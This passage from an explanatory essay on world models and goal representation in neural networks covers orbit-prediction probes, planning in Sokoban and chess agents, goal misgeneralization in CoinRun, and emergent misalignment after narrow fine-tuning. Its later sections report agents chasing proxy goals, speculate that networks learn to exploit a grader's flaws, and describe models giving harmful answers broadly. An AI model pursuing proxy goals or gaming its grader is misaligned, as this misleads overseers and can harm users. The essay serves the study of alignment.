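where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

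*Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The researchers applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples. They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, which resembles the fractured representations in image networks.

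Newton's formula for gravitational force includes the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, so a network can predict positions well without encoding it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the recovered formula was still wrong.

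Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damaged the internal representation it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment with a linear probe, leaving the network's weights unchanged. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05, and its encodings of speed and distance were weaker. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained a $1/r^2$ term, but also terms that are not in Newton's law.

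They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That can't explain all of the original result, because Vafa and colleagues used about 9,000 systems with stars of different masses when they looked for formulas. And the probe shows only that the force can be roughly decoded. Still, the experiment makes it hard to conclude that the original network had no information about force just because it predicted force badly after fine-tuning.

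*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the token vectors of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network had to learn the intervals' order. Even after 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit drawn from the recovered coordinates looked like a blurred cloud.

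On a simpler task, Liu and colleagues varied the amount of data and the number of intervals. Doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of intervals, and added noise to its inputs during training so that it learned to cope with small errors. At every amount of data tested, this version predicted orbits better than the interval version.

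What it learned depended on how far back it could look. With 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results were reversed: 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

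The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the star's pull. This worked partly because every simulated star had the same mass $M$. If the masses had varied, two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out the strength of the pull.

The network with the longer history predicted better, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. It had also learned a coherent state. Given the star's mass and the direction of travel, the ellipse and the planet's position on it determine the planet's velocity and the force on it per unit of mass. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions contain the same information about the planet's motion in different forms, and nothing in the training task favored Newton's.

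### Which premises failed

These failures have different causes, and researchers have tested some of the explanations more directly than others:

| Case | Likely problem | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | Training never shows the results of wrong turns | Second | Changing the routes helped, but the amount of data also changed |
| Taxi, random walks | The network has a map but loses its position on long trips | Fifth | Edits to activations helped; training on more such trips is untested |
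| Othello, championship games | Too few kinds of position | Second | Random games helped, but there were also almost 180 times as many |
| Othello and track, random labels | The next legal moves require only a coarser state | Second | The grouping was measured; its cause is conjecture |
| Orbits, position tokens | Training missed the simple order of the intervals | Fourth | Changing the data, the number of intervals and the input format all helped |
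| Orbits, force law | The network used another form of the state | Fifth | Changing how far back the network could look changed the form |

The reason training on shortest routes failed is less certain than the success of random walks suggests. The best route between two places can depend on many streets, so millions of such routes contain a great deal of information about the map. Storing an endpoint, a direction and a length for each of the 9,846 streets takes about 28 bits per street, or 276,000 bits. That list and a short search program would reproduce all 2.9 million training routes, so training may also have missed a much shorter description of the routes.

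But the program would have to compare many possible routes before choosing a move, and a 12-layer transformer may not have enough steps to do that. On a random walk, knowing the current intersection is enough to tell which moves are legal. Random walks may therefore have helped by making the map easier to use, rather than by containing more information about it. To test this, one could train one network on both shortest routes and a second task, naming only the streets that leave a given intersection. If the network then recovered from detours, the routes alone would have lacked a view that made the map useful. If it learned the streets but still got lost, the difficulty would lie in using the map to plan.

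## What this predicts about how agents represent goals

The taxi networks received a destination with every route, so they had to combine a goal with whatever map they had learned. If the argument for shared representations is right, an agent with many goals should encode the state of its environment once and use that encoding for all of them. The argument implies less about how the agent should encode the goals themselves, and its predictions about that depend on which goals appear in training.

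Suppose a robot on the three-by-three grid has to reach a particular cell. A network could choose the robot's moves in at least three ways:

- It could store a *reflex* for each situation, in a lookup table that pairs every combination of current cell and goal cell with a move. The table has 81 entries.
- It could keep a separate *goal signal*. The network encodes the current cell and the goal cell, compares the two, and moves up if the goal is in a higher row. Changing the goal signal redirects the robot from wherever it is.
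- It could have a *built-in goal*. The rule "move up until you hit the wall, then move left" always ends in the top-left corner, although nothing in the network encodes that corner.

A robot whose goal signal is set to the top-left corner can behave exactly like one with that corner built into its weights. Researchers can tell them apart by looking for activations that, when edited, send the robot to a different cell. The second robot has no such activations, so redirecting it requires changing its weights.

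### Goals that vary and arrive as inputs

If an agent receives different goals as inputs, the task alone requires its activations to distinguish between any two goals that call for different moves. If the argument about sharing is right, the agent will also encode the state in the same way for every goal before combining it with the goal. As in the theorem by Zhang, Chen and Chen, the benefit of sharing depends on having many tasks, which here means many goals. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, encodings of 10,000 cells and 10,000 goals would replace reflexes for 100 million combinations.

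Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, designed networks that work this way. Each network estimates a value function $V(s,g)$, whose score for state $s$ also depends on the goal $g$:

$$V(s,g) \approx h\bigl(\phi(s),\, \psi(g)\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ encodes the state, $\psi$ encodes the goal, and $h$ is a simple function such as the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products.

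On the grid, let $(r,c)$ be the robot's row and column and $(r',c')$ the goal's. Minus the squared distance between them is a usable score, because the move that raises it most is always on a shortest route. This score factors exactly:

$$-(r-r')^2-(c-c')^2 = \phi(r,c)\cdot\psi(r',c'),$$

with $\phi(r,c) = (r,\ c,\ r^2+c^2,\ 1)$ and $\psi(r',c') = (2r',\ 2c',\ -1,\ -r'^2-c'^2)$.

Suppose the robot is in the bottom-left corner, at (3,1). It can move up to (2,1), encoded as (2, 1, 5, 1), or right to (3,2), encoded as (3, 2, 13, 1).

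| Goal | Encoding of the goal | Score after "up" | Score after "right" | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2, 4, −1, −5) | −2 | −4 | Up |
| (3,3) | (6, 6, −1, −18) | −5 | −1 | Right |

The cell encodings are the same for both goals. On the larger grid, storing four numbers per cell and four per goal would take 80,000 numbers instead of 100 million scores.

Schaul and colleagues tested real value functions on a small grid divided into four rooms. Three numbers for each state and three for each goal were enough to reconstruct the values roughly. One of the three seemed to separate the corners from the interior, and the other two together identified the room. With more numbers, the agent's moves soon became optimal while the value estimates kept getting more accurate, so an agent can choose well without knowing the exact value of each state.

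The networks could also handle new goals. In a related environment, a network trained on half of the possible goals reached a useful level on the other half. In a harder test, the network was trained on goals in three of the four rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. It scored 24% on a scale where random moves score 0% and the best possible moves score 100%.

The researchers built the split between state and goal into the architecture, so these results show that the factored form works, but not that training would produce it on its own.

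### Mazes, boxes and chess

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network without such a split. The network had learned to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five area. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked where the cheese was.

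The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at an important junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

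This is how a goal signal should behave. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The network also encodes the cheese's location in at least 11 channels.

The channels encode where the cheese is, which is a fact about the state of the maze. The tendency to approach the cheese depends on how later layers use that information. A network trained to avoid cheese might well have the same 11 channels.

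Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and each level has a different layout. The agent had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game's dynamics. For each square, linear probes could predict from which side the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The predictions got better when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before moving, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

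They then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Adding the probes' directions to the activations made the agent walk the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. The same method made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes.

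*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network of the same type makes these plans. Eight of its 96 channels mark the locations of objects, mostly targets. Partial routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it. The weights that extend a route encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a world model in the dynamics sense.

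The same weights extend routes to every target, as the argument predicts. But this is partly because the architecture applies the same weights at every square. A network without this constraint might have learned separate rules for different parts of the board.

A chess network with less of this structure shows evidence of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without its usual search program. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, the network makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the network makes the third move. When the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the third move from the network's activations on the starting position with 92% accuracy.

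The network also uses this information. Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of each position and copied activations from the altered position into the run for the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying the activations at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

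They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Their results are also about future moves, not an encoding of the goal. Winning is the aim of every chess game, so the network doesn't need a signal specifying its goal.

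### A language model and a useless key

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on moving through mazes written out as text. The prompt showed the whole maze, including the goal square. A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of about 70% of cells from the activations at the end of the prompt. Its predicted goal location was less than two steps off on average, even in 15-by-15 mazes.

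There is little evidence that the model uses the encoding the probe found. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the kind of token where the probe had worked, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the maze tokens or at the token just before the answer. The model may have used the text of the maze directly instead of relying on a summary.

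Some mazes contained a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The model solved all of these. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. Another set of mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71% against 75%).

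Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. An agent can therefore encode the location of the goal it was given and still move towards something else.

An agent that makes a bad move may be pursuing the right goal with a wrong representation of its environment, rather than pursuing a competing goal. On average, 58% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal in the maze that the probe decoded from its activations. Some of these matches must be coincidences, however, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open maze.

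A goal signal also lasts only as long as the input that sets it. The next prompt can name a different square, and the same encoding of the walls would work equally well for the new goal. So a shared encoding of the state is not evidence that an agent has one goal, or that it keeps any goal from one task to the next.

### One goal that never changes

If training always rewards the same goal, the agent doesn't have to encode that goal separately. Schaul and colleagues note that with a single goal, $\psi(g)$ is constant, so the state encoding only has to give the value directly. The robot that moves up and then left is the simplest case.

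The Sokoban network combines a goal signal with a built-in preference for short routes. The targets differ between levels, and the network has channels that mark them. The penalty for each step is 0.1 in every level, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations that determine the route don't include it. The network still favors short routes because it extends each route a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the others. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

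They describe the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. If that is right, even an agent that plans explicitly can have a preference that its activations don't encode. A probe's failure to find a goal is then weak evidence that the agent doesn't have one.

This prediction is hard to refute. Under it, an unchanging goal need not be explicit but still could be, so finding an explicit encoding of such a goal wouldn't contradict the prediction. An agent that plans backwards from its goal might need to encode that goal explicitly even if the goal never changes.

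### Goals that never come apart in training

Suppose two reward functions, $R$ and $R'$, give the same reward for everything that happens in training. A training algorithm that receives only the rewards will change the weights in the same way under either one. Training on $R$ therefore can't favour $R$ over $R'$, so which goal the agent pursues in new situations depends on its inductive bias.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but the intended goal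 doesn't.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Two parts of the same agent learned different substitutes for the coin. The *actor*, which chooses moves, learned to move right, while the *critic*, which estimates future reward, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times the agent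 reached it.

A little variety in training can separate the goals. Goal misgeneralization became much less common when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These results fit the earlier point that the number of tasks doesn't measure their diversity.

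Such variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within an area in the top-right corner of mazes, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied didn't pursue a single destination, but went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They could predict which it would do with 82% accuracy from three distances, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for how many steps away it was.

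In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys that it couldn't use. Collecting a key earned nothing by itself, so the keys were distinguishable from the goal in training, unlike the end of the level in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or occur more often.

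An observer who tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour faces a similar ambiguity. Richens and colleagues recover an environment's dynamics from an agent whose goals they know, while *inverse reinforcement learning* assumes known dynamics and tries to recover the goal. Let $R$ be a vector that contains the reward for each state. By a theorem of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

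$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0$$

for every action $a$. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state. The condition therefore means that no single action leads to better states than the one the policy chooses. Many different vectors $R$ usually satisfy it.

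Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why an agent's behavior may not identify its reward function $R$. The first is that multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them never changes what an optimal agent does. This is harmless, so we can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The second is that one environment may not offer the choices that would distinguish two goals. Observing the agent in more environments can fix this, since each one adds constraints on the same $R$.

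Consider a robot in a corridor with cells A, B and C. It goes to C and stays there, so C has a reward of 1. This doesn't show how the robot ranks A and B. In a second corridor, where C is blocked off, the robot chooses B over A. A then has a reward of 0, and B has a reward of some number $x$ between 0 and 1.

In a third environment, the robot can stay in B for good or take a gamble that puts it in C for good with probability $p$ and in A otherwise. An optimal robot takes the gamble if $p$ is greater than $x$. If it accepts at $p = 0.5$ and refuses at $p = 0.25$, $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further test can halve the range.

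Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward as fully as possible. However, the observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere may do anything.

The result assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment. The maze agent doesn't obviously satisfy this assumption, because whether it goes for the cheese depends on the maze. Arghal and colleagues think such conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, which is one reason they also look at activations.

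### What the grader rewards

When a network learns many tasks from rewards, each reward is a partial view of the process that produces it. If one person or program grades all the tasks, the grader's criterion is part of the latent state, just as the players' skill was in the human chess games. The network may therefore learn to encode that criterion, which can differ from what the network's designers intended.

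Suppose a grader judges answers to 100,000 questions. In 2,000 close cases, it prefers the longer answer, although the designers wanted the more accurate one. A network that encodes only the intended criterion would have to store those cases as exceptions. Identifying one question out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so listing all 2,000 would take about 34,000 bits. The rule "in close cases, prefer the longer answer" should be much shorter. With only a few such cases, the list might be shorter than the rule.

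This argument could fail at two steps. Training may not find the shorter description, and a network might get the close cases wrong instead, since they make up only 2% of the questions. Even a network that encodes the grader's criterion might use it only to predict rewards and not to choose its answers.

The game-playing agents provide some indirect evidence. A critic is trained to predict rewards, so it should be the part of an agent most likely to encode what the grader rewards. In CoinRun, the critic learned to value the end wall instead of the coin, so even this part of the agent didn't learn the true criterion when another criterion also fit the training data. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues think the network predicts its future reward by counting the squares on its planned routes. If so, it accounts for route length when predicting rewards, but not when comparing routes.

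Neither game can show whether an agent would learn a grader's mistakes, because in both a program rewarded exactly what the designers intended. A direct test would need a grader with a known, consistent flaw. Researchers could use this grader to train a network on many kinds of task, then check whether the network also exploits the flaw in a kind of task that was never graded during training.

### Broad dispositions from narrow training

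A tendency that applies everywhere can be simpler than one that applies only in some situations, because the narrower one also has to specify when it applies. Training on a narrow set of examples could therefore produce a broad change in behaviour.

Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is $b = w_0 + w_1 t$, where $t$ is 1 for questions about finance and 0 for all others. Both weights start at 0, and further training on harmful financial advice pushes $b$ towards 1 for finance questions. The two weights affect those answers equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at $w_0 = w_1 = 0.5$. The tendency is then 1 for finance and 0.5 for everything else.

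The narrow solution, $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1$, would fit the training data just as well, but its sum of squared weights is 1 instead of 0.5. Adding harmless answers on other topics to the training data would lead to the narrow solution, because "harmful" would no longer fit the data as well as "harmful about finance".

Language models show a pattern of this kind, called *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Turner and colleagues found the same effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

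Soligo, Turner and colleagues later compared the general solution with a narrow one and, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, found the general one much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. This result is close to the efficiency theory of grokking.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and found that the better it fitted this advice, the more harmful its answers to other questions usually became. They tried 29 schedules for changing the size of the training steps, but none produced a model that fitted the financial data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

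This supports the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach by ordinary fine-tuning, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tested the schedules on one model and one dataset, and nothing in that dataset rewarded good behaviour on other topics. They also note that all the runs may have ended in the same kind of solution.

A rival explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Companies first train their models on large amounts of text, then train them to be harmless. Fine-tuning on anything else might erase part of the harmlessness training, so the model could behave harmfully without having learned a general disposition to cause harm.

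Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that removing a model's refusals in one domain can cause misalignment elsewhere.

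Forgetting alone doesn't explain everything, since it should make a fine-tuned model behave like the model before its safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared the two on 320 questions about harmful topics. The average harmlessness scores differed significantly for all seven fine-tuned models, and the correlation between the two sets of scores across questions averaged only about 0.3. The extra harm from the downvoted answers also suggests that the content of the training data matters, so both causes may contribute.

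The change is also uneven. In one comparison, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others. The model's activations on the questions *before* the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of this variation. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. The shifts were more alike for test questions whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training questions.

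This suggests that a change spreads through representations that different topics already share, as new facts about Atlantis did when Park introduced them through angles. It is weaker evidence that the models have a goal, because a model with a single lasting aim to cause harm should pursue it wherever it can, and these models answered many questions normally.

Fine-tuned models may produce misaligned behaviour in different ways. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for this behaviour in models fine-tuned separately, and used a direction from one model to suppress the behaviour in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* points out that this does not establish whether the same internal components cause the behaviour in each model. Two models could use different attention heads to shift their activations in the same direction, and a head that is active in both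 could have a different effect in each.
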